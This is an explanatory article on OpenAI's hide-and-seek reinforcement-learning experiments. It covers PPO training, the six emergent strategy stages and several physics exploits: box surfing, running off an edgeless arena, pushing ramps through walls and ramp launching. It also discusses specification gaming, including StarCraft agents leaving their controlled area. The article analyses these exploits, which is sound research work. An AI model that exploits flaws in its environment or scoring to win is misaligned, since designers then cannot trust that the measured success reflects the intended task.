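# Staged emergence of physics exploits in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments

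## The game, the training method and the terms

Box surfing is a strategy that simulated agents discovered in 2019 while the AI company OpenAI was training them to play hide-and-seek. A seeker walks up a ramp onto a box, grabs the box and pushes itself forward, carrying the box along with it. It rides to the fort where the hiders have shut themselves in, where it can see over the wall or jump inside. The lead researcher, Bowen Baker, told Thor Benson of the news site Inverse (2019), "We were probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge."

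Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, reported up to six successive strategies, most of which countered the one before. Box surfing was the fifth and appeared after hundreds of millions of games. Two claims about machine learning rely on this experiment. One is that a rare exploit soon dominates behaviour once a learning system finds it. The other is that competition between learners finds things that other ways of exploring miss. Whether the results support either claim depends a good deal on how the game is scored and how the agents learn.

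### The game

A game, or episode, lasts 240 time steps in the main environment. The simulator generates a new layout each time, with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps and a random arrangement of fixed walls. The boxes are too tall for an agent to climb without a ramp, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research, computes how everything moves and collides.

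Agents have three kinds of action, which they can combine in one step. They can apply a force to their own bodies to move or turn, grab a nearby object in front of them, and lock an object in place. A grabbed object stays attached until the agent lets go. Nobody can move a locked object, and only the team that locked it can unlock it. If a hider locks a ramp, the seekers can't move it, but they can still walk up it.

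Each agent receives the positions and velocities of the objects and players that are in front of it and in its line of sight, plus distance readings from sensors around its body, rather than images. The agents started with random network weights, so they had no prior knowledge of what a ramp is for. *AgentGarten* (2026) contrasts this with its own pretrained agents, which play a variant of the game from rendered images.

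Under the scoring rules on OpenAI's website, nobody scores during the first 40% of the episode (96 steps), when the seekers cannot move and the hiders can run or build. On each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, so a well-hidden hider still loses a point when a teammate is visible. Every seeker gets the opposite score. Penalties aside, an agent's total for the game lies between −144 and +144.

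An agent that strays too far outside the play area receives a reward of −10. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, traces this rule to early builds in which the arena had no edge and hiders learned to grab a wall and run away behind it indefinitely. The designers then added outer walls and the penalty.

Agents receive no other reward, so they get nothing for touching a box, finishing a fort or visiting a new corner of the arena. If an agent learns to do these things reliably, it is probably because doing so affected whether seekers could see hiders.

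### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, the environment returns a reward, and a training procedure adjusts the agent's policy so that it collects more reward over time. The policy is the trained network's rule for choosing actions. The network takes in the agent's observations and outputs a probability for each available action, and the agent draws its action at random according to those probabilities. Even a well-trained agent therefore occasionally takes an action that its policy gives a low probability, and new behaviour has to start with such actions.

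To learn from a game, the procedure has to work out which actions deserve credit. The raw score is a poor guide, because a seeker in an open field with the hiders in front of it will do well whatever it tries. So the procedure uses the advantage: how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in the same situation. Take a seeker outside a sealed fort with 100 scoring steps to go. If such forts nearly always hold, the average from here is close to −100. Now suppose that in one game the seeker gets over the wall after 20 steps and keeps the hiders in view until the end. It collects −20 and then +80, which makes 60, and the actions that got it there have an advantage of about 160. (These are made-up numbers, and they ignore discounting, the usual practice of counting later rewards for slightly less.)

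A second network, the critic, estimates the average. In Baker and colleagues' experiments, the critic receives information about the entire arena during training, including whatever the walls hide from the agent. This helps it judge how good a position was, but the policy never receives the same information, and each agent acts only on its own observations and memory.

A policy-gradient method then shifts the network's weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less so. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of the direction in which to shift them:

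$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ assigns to action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$, $A_i$ is the estimated advantage, and the average runs over a batch of $N$ recorded steps. An action absent from the batch contributes no term to this average, however good it would have been.

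Games cost computing time, so it is tempting to take many learning steps on the same batch. Schulman and colleagues found that with the plain method this often changes the policy so much that it ruins it. Their remedy is Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, the method behind the hide-and-seek agents. It tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, $\rho_i = p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)/p_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i)$, and maximises the batch average of

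$$\ell_i = \begin{cases} A_i\,\min(\rho_i,\ 1+\epsilon) & \text{if } A_i \ge 0 \\ A_i\,\max(\rho_i,\ 1-\epsilon) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula clips the ratio. Once the ratio rises above $1+\epsilon$ for an action that did well, or falls below $1-\epsilon$ for one that did badly, moving it further in that direction doesn't improve the objective. Baker and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. For example, if an action that did well has a probability of 0.010, raising it to 0.012 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing until the next batch of games, which starts from the new value. If the action did badly, the incentive to lower its probability stops at 0.008. When an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction, no clipping applies and the full penalty counts. Probabilities can still move beyond these limits, because the same weights serve every situation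 and a change that improves the objective in one can push a probability too far in another.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, also in MuJoCo, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best of the settings they tried. With neither clipping nor any other penalty on large changes, the average was −0.39. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts PPO among the most popular algorithms of its type, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still starts from the clipped objective.

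PPO can also include an entropy bonus, which Schulman and colleagues recommend "to ensure sufficient exploration". Entropy measures how spread out the action probabilities are. It is highest when every action is equally likely and zero when the policy always does the same thing. In hide-and-seek the bonus had a weight of 0.01, and nothing else directly encouraged varied actions. The bonus discourages the policy from becoming fully predictable from one step to the next, but it doesn't reward reaching somewhere new, so a seeker jittering against a wall can earn as much of it as one that climbs onto a box. Intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states whatever the task, would reward the climb, but the agents that learned to surf were trained without it.

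PPO is an on-policy method, so it learns only from games that the current or a very recent policy played. The system plays a batch of games, computes the advantages, makes a few passes of updates, discards the batch and plays again. Some other methods store old experience and can learn from a single success many times. In PPO, a lucky box ride affects learning only around the time it happens. If those updates don't make another ride likely enough to occur soon, later updates can erase the gain. The number of games partly makes up for this. Baker told Benson that about 4,000 games ran in parallel for five days, nearly 500 million in all. Over that many games, an event with a one-in-a-million chance per game would happen several hundred times.

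### Opponents that learn

The agents trained by self-play, meaning that the same learning system controlled both teams, with no human or scripted players. All hiders and seekers shared one set of network weights, but each agent observed and acted separately.

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) explain that self-play is appealing because the learner always has an opponent of suitable difficulty. They add that a learner that forgets how to beat its older versions may cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, so successful systems generally play against a variety of past versions as well as the latest one. Baker and colleagues do not mention using past versions as opponents, so it seems safest to assume that their seekers faced hiders running the current policy.

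The word "autocurriculum" also comes from Leibo and colleagues. In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks ordered to make the hard ones learnable, and a researcher normally designs it. An autocurriculum is a sequence of new tasks that learners create for one another as their strategies change. Once hiders can build a fort, seekers have the new task of getting into it, even though the rules have not changed. Leibo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a solitary version of Go in which one player tries to surround as much of the board as possible. The player lines the edge with stones and then has nothing left to learn. With an opponent who places stones in the way, the game can occupy people for millennia.

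Leibo and colleagues call the mechanism "exploration by exploitation". The learner keeps doing whatever currently scores best, but its opponents keep changing what that is, so the learner ends up in situations it would not have sought out. They offered this as a hypothesis and stated that nothing guarantees a continuing supply of new challenges.

A stage is one of the six successive strategies that Baker and colleagues named in the hide-and-seek experiments, from running and chasing to the hiders' defence against surfing. A plateau is a stretch of training in which no new strategy appears. The reward curve doesn't reliably show plateaus, because reward can stay flat when both sides improve at the same pace, and Baker and colleagues note that a new skill need not change a team's reward. The policy may also keep changing during a plateau, since the probability of a rare manoeuvre could rise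 gradually without anyone watching the games being able to tell.

### What counts as a physics exploit

A physics exploit is a winning behaviour that depends on a property of the simulation the designers did not intend agents to use. Identifying one therefore requires some evidence of what the designers intended. Quanta Magazine reported that the OpenAI team had predicted the chasing and the forts, and that none of the first four strategies surprised them. Fort building is not an exploit under this definition, because the designers supplied movable boxes that block sight and the hiders used them for that purpose. Surfing is an exploit because it relies on an agent being able to keep propelling itself while standing on the box it is holding. OpenAI wrote that the agents found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

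Dharna and colleagues call that property a bug. But the OpenAI caption they reprint attributes surfing to the agents' actuation mechanism, the rule that turns a chosen action into a force on the body, which applies whether or not the agent is on the ground. By that account, the engine computed what the designers had specified, but they had not anticipated a seeker on top of a box. The definition of a physics exploit covers both oversights like this and errors in how an engine handles contact.

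The hide-and-seek exploits differ from failures caused by a badly written reward. Dharna and colleagues describe such a failure in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent scored about 20 percent more than human players by circling a lagoon and hitting the same reappearing targets, without ever finishing the race. That score did not measure what the designers cared about, but the hide-and-seek reward did. A seeker that surfs to a fort has found the hiders, and a human referee watching the lines of sight would award the same points. The problem is that the environment's physics differed from what the designers thought they had built, so the hide-and-seek objective can stay as it is.

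Dharna and colleagues separate the two kinds by how they are fixed. A flawed reward generally needs a new reward, and a flawed environment needs a change to the environment. Designers could stop surfing, for example, by preventing agents from pushing themselves when they are off the floor, without changing the reward. Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary is fuzzy. The hiders who ran off behind a wall are a borderline case, since the designers responded with both outer walls and a penalty in the reward.

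*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses a broader definition. It counts the training environment as well as the reward as part of a task's specification, so an agent that exploits a simulator and one that farms a bad score are both gaming the specification. In the simulator case, they argue, the fault lies in the designers' abstraction, an assumption about the physics that they may not have realized they were making. The disagreement is about terminology, and box surfing fits both accounts. But the narrower term preserves a distinction between the CoastRunners agent, which followed points that the game gave for each target, and a seeker, which got nothing for climbing onto a box until the ride let it see a hider.

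## Six stages of strategy and when each appeared

The agents began with random movement, and for about the first 25 million episodes they learned only to run away and chase. Baker and colleagues count this as the first stage. The hiders then started building shelters by pushing boxes together or against existing walls and locking them in place. They stayed inside these shelters and often split the work of building them, with each hider bringing its own box to the site.

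After another 75 million episodes, at around 100 million in total, the seekers learned to push a ramp to the edge of a fort, climb it and jump over the wall. Only 10 million episodes later, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from where they would build, and lock them there while the seekers were still frozen in the preparation phase. Quanta Magazine also shows hiders pulling the ramps into the fort with them.

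A fort with no ramp near it seemed to leave the seekers with nothing to climb, and Quanta Magazine reports that Baker and colleagues suspected this stage would be the last. Training continued, and after a total of 380 million episodes the seekers were surfing. They moved a box to a locked ramp, which they could still climb, then used the ramp to get onto the box and ride it. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box they weren't using before building their shelter.

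*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* doesn't give a date for this last stage in its text, but its plot of reward marks all six stages on an axis that ends at 500 million episodes. Quanta Magazine puts surf defence at 458 million games. Chester and DeMont put it at 450 million in *Emergent tool use from multi-agent interaction*, a course presentation at Worcester Polytechnic Institute. Quanta Magazine also puts surfing at "almost 390 million" games rather than 380 million, so the later dates are probably accurate to within about 10 million.

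| Stage | Team that changed | Appears after (million episodes) | Wait since previous stage (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | both | start of training | – |
| Fort building | hiders | 25 | 25 |
| Ramp use | seekers | 100 | 75 |
| Ramp defence | hiders | 110 | 10 |
| Box surfing | seekers | 380 | 270 |
| Surf defence | hiders | 450–458 | 70–78 |

### The long wait before surfing

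The first four stages together took 110 million episodes. The plateau between ramp defence and surfing then lasted about 270 million, or 71% of all the training before surfing appeared.

A different passage in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* gives a later date for ramp defence, which takes the default setup 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion frames, over 34 hours of training. Those two counts are consistent, since a game lasts 240 steps, but they don't match the 110 million episodes in the chronology, and Baker and colleagues don't explain the difference. The larger number comes from a comparison of training setups, so it may describe other runs. It may also mark when ramp defence was well established, and 110 million when it first became noticeable. With the later date, the wait for surfing falls to about 248 million episodes, or 65% of training up to that point,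 which is still by far the longest wait between stages.

The 34-hour figure works out to about 3.9 million games an hour. If that speed held throughout, the agents went nearly three days without a new strategy in a run that lasted about five. Anyone checking on the run during those three days would have had good reason to think no more strategies would appear.

The researchers also trained agents in a simpler environment, with less variation between layouts, where progress did stop at ramp defence. According to *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Interaction*, a student report on the experiment by Ortega and Rodríguez (2019), hiders began blocking doors with boxes after 2.69 million episodes, seekers began using the ramp after 8.62 million, and hiders began moving the ramp out of reach after 14.5 million. No further strategy had appeared by 43.4 million episodes, where the record ends.

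Ortega and Rodríguez describe the game as stuck at that point. The simpler environment may have made surfing, the fifth stage, much harder to find, or training may just have stopped too early. The run lasted only three times as long as it took to reach ramp defence. In the main environment, ramp defence took 110 million episodes, so a run three times that long would have ended at 330 million, 50 million episodes before surfing appeared.

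### How the researchers identified the stages

Baker and colleagues relied on reward curves, counts of what happened to the boxes and ramps, and watching games. The reward curve shows which team is gaining but not how, because a seeker earns the same points whether it jumps into a fort from a ramp or surfs there.

The object measurements are more informative. For boxes and ramps separately, the researchers tracked the farthest that any one moved and how many were locked. They measured each over the whole game and over the preparation phase alone, giving eight curves. Seekers can't move during preparation, so anything that moves or locks then is the hiders' doing. OpenAI acknowledges in its post on the experiment that distance can be ambiguous because it doesn't show which way an object moved. A seeker pushing a ramp towards a fort and a hider dragging one away can produce the same number.

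Most of the stages are visible in these curves. When hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked boxes much more during preparation. Ramp use appeared as more ramp movement in the main phase, and surf defence as more boxes locked before the seekers were released. Surfing had no curve of its own, and Baker and colleagues report only "a slight increase" in box movement during the main phase, so the evidence that seekers surfed comes mainly from watching them do it. That evidence is good, because a seeker riding a box across the arena is hard to mistake for anything else, but a video of one game doesn't show how common surfing was across games.

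The researchers also don't set a threshold for when a stage begins, such as the first game in which a strategy works or the point at which it appears in half of all games, so the boundaries are a matter of judgement. This probably makes little difference to the order of the stages, which follows from the strategies themselves. For example, hiders have no need to lock ramps away until seekers are using them. The missing threshold matters more for claims about speed, because a looser definition of "appeared" could move the start of a stage by millions of episodes.

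Each curve is the average of three independent training runs, which are also drawn individually as dotted lines. Baker and colleagues give one date per stage rather than one per run, and they report "as many as six" strategies, which doesn't necessarily mean that all six appeared in every run. They found all six again when they gave each agent its own network weights, so surfing also occurred outside the three plotted runs.

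Averaging can also make a sudden change look gradual. Suppose surfing took over abruptly in each of the three runs, but at 340, 380 and 420 million episodes. The average would climb in three steps over 80 million episodes. Three runs also give little basis for judging how typical a wait of 270 million episodes is, since a single run that was slow by chance could account for a good part of it.

### Did the discoveries soon dominate?

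Baker compared the process to evolution when he spoke to Quanta Magazine. When one side learns a skill, he said, "It's a beneficial mutation, and they keep it." Baker and colleagues don't publish the share of games in which a seeker surfs for any point in training, so readers can't test the stronger claim that a rare exploit, once found, soon dominates behaviour.

If that share were available for every point in training, it would show how long seekers took to make their first successful ride, how long surfing then took to become common, and how often they still surfed when training stopped. An exploit that "soon dominates" has to spread quickly and end up with a large share of play, however long it took to discover.

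The date of 380 million episodes marks when the seekers surfed well enough for the researchers to notice, which doesn't exactly match any of these. The first lucky ride must have come earlier, but no published curve shows how much earlier. It could have come at 150 million episodes, with surfing then spreading very slowly, or at 375 million, with surfing then spreading very quickly. Only the second case would fit the claim. The 270 million episodes are therefore best read as the wait for a noticeable strategy, including at least some of the time it took to spread.

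The slight rise in box movement might seem to count against dominance, but it is compatible with almost any share. Let $q$ be the share of games with surfing, and let $d$ be the average distance that surfing adds, in those games, to the movement of the box that travelled furthest. If nothing else changes, the average over all games rises by

$$\Delta M = q\,d.$$

A rise of 0.3 metres, to use a made-up figure, could mean that seekers surfed in 10% of games and added 3 metres each time, or that they surfed in 60% of games and added half a metre. Small additions are plausible because the measurement tracks only the box that moved furthest. If a hider has already moved one box across the arena during preparation, a seeker can ride another some way without changing the game's maximum. Seekers may also push boxes for other reasons, so surfing may not account for all of the slight rise.

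The hiders' responses give some indirect evidence of how quickly ramp use spread. Dragging ramps to the edge of the arena takes time that hiders could spend on their fort, so it helps them only if seekers use ramps often enough to be a threat. The hiders were doing it within about 10 million episodes of the point given for ramp use. Ramp use therefore probably went from noticeable to a serious problem within about two and a half hours of training, which makes "soon" a fair description for the third stage.

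The hiders took longer to respond to surfing, about 70 to 78 million episodes, or 18 to 20 hours. One explanation is that surfing spread more slowly than ramp use and for a long time did the hiders little harm. Another is that the response was harder to learn. Every game has two ramps but can have up to nine boxes, and a seeker may need only one unlocked box to surf. A hider that locks one extra box by chance might therefore gain nothing and have little reason to lock another. The published curves can't be used to tell these explanations apart. They do suggest that by about 450 million episodes surfing had become common enough to change the hiders' behaviour, but not that it had become dominant.

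### Hider reward after surf defence

The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had discovered how to prevent surfing. Baker and colleagues think this is probably because a team of one or two hiders often can't lock every box before the seekers are released. This is plausible, since a lone hider in a game with nine boxes and two ramps has 96 steps to lock eleven objects. Even if it spends no time building, it has fewer than nine steps to reach, face and lock each one.

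The researchers also measured how many boxes teams of different sizes locked during preparation. Teams of two locked 25% more than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The researchers take this as a sign that larger teams divide the labour. If time were the only limit, though, one might expect larger gains from doubling or tripling the number of hiders. Part of the reason could be that some games have only three boxes, which a single hider may manage alone. The results are consistent with the explanation about time but do not confirm it.

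Because the two teams receive opposite scores, a falling reward for the hiders means the seekers were keeping them in view for more of the game. Surfing may still have been spreading faster than the defence against it, and seekers may also have been getting better at ordinary searching. Either way, finding a counter-strategy did not restore the hiders' position, so the sixth stage is better understood as the arrival of a defence than as the end of surfing.

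If the explanation about time is right, surfing and surf defence probably coexisted until training stopped. Hiders with enough teammates or few boxes could lock everything, but seekers could still surf against a lone hider who had too many boxes to lock. Ortega and Rodríguez also report a 5% chance that training would use a policy drawn at random from past versions, so a seeker late in training could still meet hiders that had never learned to lock boxes.

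Surfing wouldn't appear in every game, because a seeker doesn't need it when a hider is standing in the open and can't do it unless it can reach both a ramp and an unlocked box. A share of 30% could mean that seekers surfed nearly every time it was worth doing, or that they passed up most of their chances. The way to tell is to compare the number of games in which surfing was both possible and useful with the number in which it happened.

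### What a flat reward curve can hide

A flat reward curve doesn't show that learning has stopped, because both teams can improve at the same pace. Suppose the seekers have a hider in view for half of the scoring steps at 150 million episodes and again at 350 million, so both teams average zero reward at both points. In between, the hiders may have learned to finish a fort in half the time while the seekers learned to search the arena twice as fast.

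A match between old and new policies would be more revealing. If hiders from episode 350 million did better against the seekers from episode 150 million than the hiders from episode 150 million did, the hiders had learned something in the meantime. Rating systems such as Elo, which ranks chess players by their results against one another, extend this idea to many versions of a policy. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that such ratings track improvement more reliably than reward does. They don't show whether a better rating comes from a new strategy or from doing an old one more precisely. OpenAI proposes a different measurement, testing agents on separate tasks that each target one ability.

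Baker and colleagues used these tasks to compare policies from all six stages. In one, Lock and Return, an agent has to find a box, lock it and go back to where it started. Performance kept improving across the stages. This is some evidence that the agents were learning general skills beyond the strategies the stages are named after, since remembering the way back is not itself a way to win at hide-and-seek. But the comparison includes only one policy per stage, and the policies for ramp defence and surfing may be hundreds of millions of episodes apart. Any improvement between them could have built up steadily during the plateau or come late, along with surfing.

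The same uncertainty applies to surfing. During the plateau, seekers may have been improving at the steps surfing requires, such as carrying a box to a locked ramp or climbing from one object to another, without yet completing a ride. Or they may have been no closer to surfing at 370 million episodes than at 120 million, and then had a lucky run of games. Counts of these steps during training would help distinguish the two possibilities, but the published curves combine them with every other movement of a box.

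## The physics exploits one by one

OpenAI saw four physics exploits while developing the game. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists them all in its article on the work.

| Exploit | Team | What makes it possible | Reported change by the designers | Reported date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | seekers | the rule for how agents move | none | 380 million episodes |
| Endless running | hiders | an arena without an edge | outer walls and a penalty | early builds, no episode count |
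| Ramp removal | hiders | an error in simulated contact | none in the main environment | none |
| Ramp launching | seekers | probably an error in simulated contact | none | none |

### Box surfing

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes one full game in which a lone hider locks both ramps and shuts itself into a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall. The seeker drags a square box next to a locked ramp, jumps from the ramp onto the box, surfs the box to the edge of the fort and jumps inside.

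The ride works because of how agents move. They are spheres without legs, and when one moves, the simulator applies a horizontal force to its body, as if it carried a small jet engine. The force is the same whether the agent is on the floor or on top of something. Grabbing binds the agent to the box, so the two travel as a single body. If $F$ is the force, $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the masses of agent and box, $\mu$ is the friction coefficient of the floor and $g$ is gravity, their acceleration $a$ while sliding is given by

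$$(m_a+m_b)\,a = F-\mu\,(m_a+m_b)\,g.$$

The pair speeds up whenever the force is greater than the friction, because the simulation doesn't apply an equal backward force to the box. A person standing on a real box can't do this, because their feet push the box backwards as hard as the box pushes them forwards, and the two forces cancel.

The seeker also has to grab the box. Without the grab, only friction between agent and box could pull the box along, and that friction is at most $\mu m_a g$ if all the surfaces are equally rough. Friction from the floor can resist with up to $\mu(m_a+m_b)g$, which is always more, so the agent would slide off while the box stayed still. Surfing therefore requires both that agents can push themselves wherever they are and that they can grab an object they are standing on.

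Changing either rule could prevent surfing. If agents could push themselves only while touching the floor, they could no longer climb ramps, which would eliminate the third stage as well as the fifth. Preventing agents from grabbing an object they are on top of would be a narrower fix. The designers could also make the simulator apply an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent is standing on. The floor or a locked ramp would absorb that force, but on a loose box it would cancel the agent's push.

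Baker and colleagues report no such change. In the published runs, only the hiders countered surfing, by locking the boxes. The researchers count surfing among the six stages they present as evidence of growing complexity, but in their discussion they list it with the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should avoid. If they had prevented surfing, they would probably have had four stages to report, since surf defence has no purpose without it.

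### Endless running

In early builds where the arena had no edge, hiders used their head start to run away with a shield. An agent can grab only what is in front of it, so to keep the shield between itself and its pursuers, a hider has to face them and run backwards. Dharna and colleagues describe a hider doing this.

The head start is worth a great deal in an arena without limits. Suppose the early builds had the same timing as the published game, and a hider and a seeker leave from the same place in a straight line. By the end of the game, a hider moving at speed $v$ has covered $240v$ and a seeker moving at speed $u$ has covered $144u$. The seeker draws level only if

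$$\frac{u}{v} \ge \frac{240}{144} \approx 1.67.$$

A hider could therefore lose up to 40% of its speed to the weight of the shield and still finish ahead.

Accounts of this exploit differ. According to Packt Hub, hiders took a box and ran with it "in rare cases", when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. Dharna and colleagues write that hiders took a wall and would always win. Both could be right about the results if the strategy emerged in few training runs but seekers couldn't counter it when it did. The wall may have been a box, since interior walls in the published game don't move, but every game has at least three elongated boxes that could easily be mistaken for sections of wall.

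Dharna and colleagues cite OpenAI's post and their co-author Jeff Clune as the sources for their account. Clune gave feedback on the hide-and-seek paper but did not co-write it, so details that appear only in their account, such as running backwards, are probably second-hand.

They also write that the designers added the penalty "presumably as an extra backup" to the outer walls. A single deduction of 10 points for leaving an 18-metre square would hardly discourage a strategy that can turn a score of −144 into +144. The penalty makes more sense if it applies on every step outside the square, because staying hidden for one step improves a hider's score by at most 2 points.

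A wall makes running away impossible, provided that the simulator reliably stops things from passing through it, while a penalty leaves it possible but removes the incentive. Neither repair prevents hiders from carrying shields, which they also did in some test versions of the game without walls. Using a box as a shield was legitimate, but the unlimited space turned it into an exploit.

### Ramp removal

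Hiders usually locked ramps at the edge of the play area, but OpenAI also saw them remove ramps from the game. Dharna and colleagues explain that when a hider pushes a ramp into a corner at the right angle, the ramp goes through the wall to where seekers can't reach it. Benson also reported in 2019 that agents pushed ramps through the outside walls at certain angles.

Removing both ramps is a better defence than locking them, because seekers can still climb a locked ramp. It prevents both ramp use and surfing, so hiders don't need to lock up to nine boxes.

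Ramp removal probably wasn't common in the runs where surfing appeared, because the seekers needed many games with a ramp still in the arena to learn to surf. Perhaps the hiders never found the trick, or couldn't do it reliably. The designers may have closed the gap before those runs began, although they don't report doing so.

OpenAI blames MuJoCo's contact physics but doesn't explain what goes wrong. MuJoCo calculates motion in small time steps and treats contacts as slightly soft, so two objects can overlap a little before the engine pushes them apart. One plausible explanation is that a hider's steady push wedges the ramp so far into the corner that the engine pushes it out on the far side.

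Shorter time steps would probably help, because the engine would have more chances to correct an overlap before it grew. But halving the step doubles the number of calculations, which adds a lot of computation over hundreds of millions of games. Thicker walls might require less. In the simpler environment with fixed interior walls, Baker and colleagues penalised agents for taking an object outside as well as for leaving, which would discourage ramp removal there. They don't say whether they added the penalty for that reason.

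The outer walls helped stop the endless running, but hiders could push ramps through them. This form of ramp removal must therefore have appeared in a later build than those without outer walls.

### Ramp launching

OpenAI announced the fourth exploit on Twitter on September 17, 2019, in a post that The Sociable reproduces. Seekers learned that they could "launch themselves upward" by running at a wall with a ramp at a suitable angle. This presumably lets a seeker see or get over a wall without first setting up a ramp and climbing it.

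There is less evidence for this exploit than for the others. Baker and colleagues mention agents exploiting inaccuracies in the physics simulation but don't describe this exploit. Dharna and colleagues leave it out. The articles in The Sociable and Packt Hub repeat OpenAI's announcement and add no independent observations.

It isn't certain that launching depends on an error. A real cyclist who rides fast up a ramp also leaves the top moving upwards. A body travelling at speed $v$ can rise by at most $v^2/2g$ from its own momentum, or about 46 centimetres at 3 metres per second. The agent's push can add some height while it is on the slope. If seekers rose much higher than momentum and pushing allow, the extra energy must have come from the way the engine handled the collision between ramp, wall and agent. OpenAI doesn't report how high they went, but it introduced the work by writing that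 agents had learned to "break our simulated physics", which makes a contact error the likelier explanation.

### Whether surfing is a simulator bug

Baker and colleagues trace surfing to a rule that let agents use a force to move wherever they were, and they list inaccuracies of the physics simulation separately among the exploits. OpenAI set this rule, while MuJoCo only provides a way to apply forces to bodies. Dharna and colleagues call surfing a simulator bug and insert "in MuJoCo" in brackets when they quote OpenAI on the agents' actuation mechanism, which makes the engine look responsible.

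Switching to a more accurate physics engine, as an engineer who accepted the word "bug" might do, would not stop surfing, because even a perfect engine would apply the force that the movement rule specifies. Fixing it requires changing OpenAI's own code for moving and grabbing. For ramp removal, a more accurate contact calculation might stop a ramp from slipping through a wall, while a new rule about grabbing boxes would not.

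When the cause of an exploit is unclear, as with ramp launching, designers could script the manoeuvre and repeat it with shorter and shorter time steps. If the effect fades as the steps shrink, it comes from numerical error, and if it stays the same, it probably comes from the environment's rules. OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

Dharna and colleagues classify exploits by how they are repaired, which doesn't settle such cases. In another of their anecdotes, agents trained to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II learned to run outside the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought quite competently on their behalf. The designers changed the boundary, so Dharna and colleagues class this as exploiting the environment. They add that the same behaviour would have counted as hacking the reward if the designers had penalised the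 agents instead. Classifying exploits by cause is more useful to someone who still has to choose a repair, because the classification doesn't depend on which repair they choose.

### When the exploits appeared

Box surfing is the only exploit for which the training record shows when it emerged. Endless running appeared in early builds, and no source reports how many games hiders needed to learn it. It may not have taken many, because running away was among the first things agents learned in the published game, and for endless running a hider only had to grab a box as well.

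Ramp removal and ramp launching have no reported dates, so their earliest plausible dates can only be inferred from when they would have become useful. Hiders have little reason to remove ramps before seekers start using them, which happened at about 100 million episodes in the main environment. Launching over a fort is pointless until hiders build forts, which they began doing at about 25 million. These estimates apply only if the runs that produced the exploits resembled the main ones.

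Neither exploit necessarily followed a long plateau. Once hiders were regularly dragging ramps to the edge of the arena, some ramps would have ended up in corners by chance, and a hider that kept pushing might soon have discovered the gap. Seekers already pushing ramps against forts could likewise have hit a wall at the angle that launched them. But both exploits may instead have taken hundreds of millions of games. The long wait before surfing is a single case, so it can't establish that physics exploits in general appear only after long plateaus.

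### What anecdotes can show about frequency

OpenAI wrote that it is "quite often the case" that agents exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways. This claim deserves some weight because the team had watched many runs that it never published. But the team doesn't say how many builds it tried or how many had exploits. Endless running is the only individual exploit whose frequency it indicates, with the phrase "in rare cases".

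Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers and conclude that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI". They put out a call for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, especially in ways that could seem unsafe, and also approached researchers who had told them such stories before. They didn't ask for reports of projects in which agents had behaved as expected, so the collection can't show what share of projects produce exploits.

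Suppose researchers had run 10,000 projects and 1% had produced an exploit. If about a quarter of those 100 exploits were sent in, the collection would have 26 reports. If 52% of the projects had produced an exploit, it would also have 26 reports if researchers sent in one in 200 of the 5,200 exploits. The numbers are invented apart from the 26. The collection would look the same in both cases, although exploits would be 52 times as common in the second.

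The similarity between some of the cases gives Dharna and colleagues a better argument. When researchers let trials continue after a simulated humanoid fell over, it learned to glide along on its hips with its feet barely touching the ground. Years earlier, an evolutionary algorithm had produced a six-legged robot that flipped onto its back and moved without using its feet. Since the training methods differed, the exploit can't be a quirk of one algorithm. Dharna and colleagues cite such parallels to support the claim that "mischief" is the rule for AI agents, but two similar cases from a collection of surprising ones are weak evidence.

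The selection can also leave out exploits. A seeker that gains a few centimetres from a faulty collision is less memorable on video than one riding a box across the arena, and may never attract attention. Not all memorable behaviour is an exploit, either. In a variant of the game with food, hiders surprised the researchers by trapping the seekers in a corner, which required no flaw in the physics.

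Anecdotes are much better evidence that something is possible than of how often it happens. One video of a surfing seeker is enough to show that the environment permits surfing, and a designer can act on it without knowing how common surfing is. To measure frequency, the researchers could have counted exploits automatically, since the simulator computes the position of every object at every step. A ramp outside the outer walls would count as a ramp removal, and a box that moves while the agent holding it stands on top would count as a surf. Counting these events in every run, including the runs where nothing surprising happened, would have shown when each exploit appeared and in what share of games it occurred.

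## What speeds, delays or prevents the later stages

The timings of the six stages come from one version of the game and one training setup. Baker and colleagues also tested changes to how much play the agents learned from at once, how much the layouts varied, what information the networks received and what earned points. Most of these tests measured only the time to ramp defence, the fourth stage, so few of the results directly concern surfing.

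### Batch size

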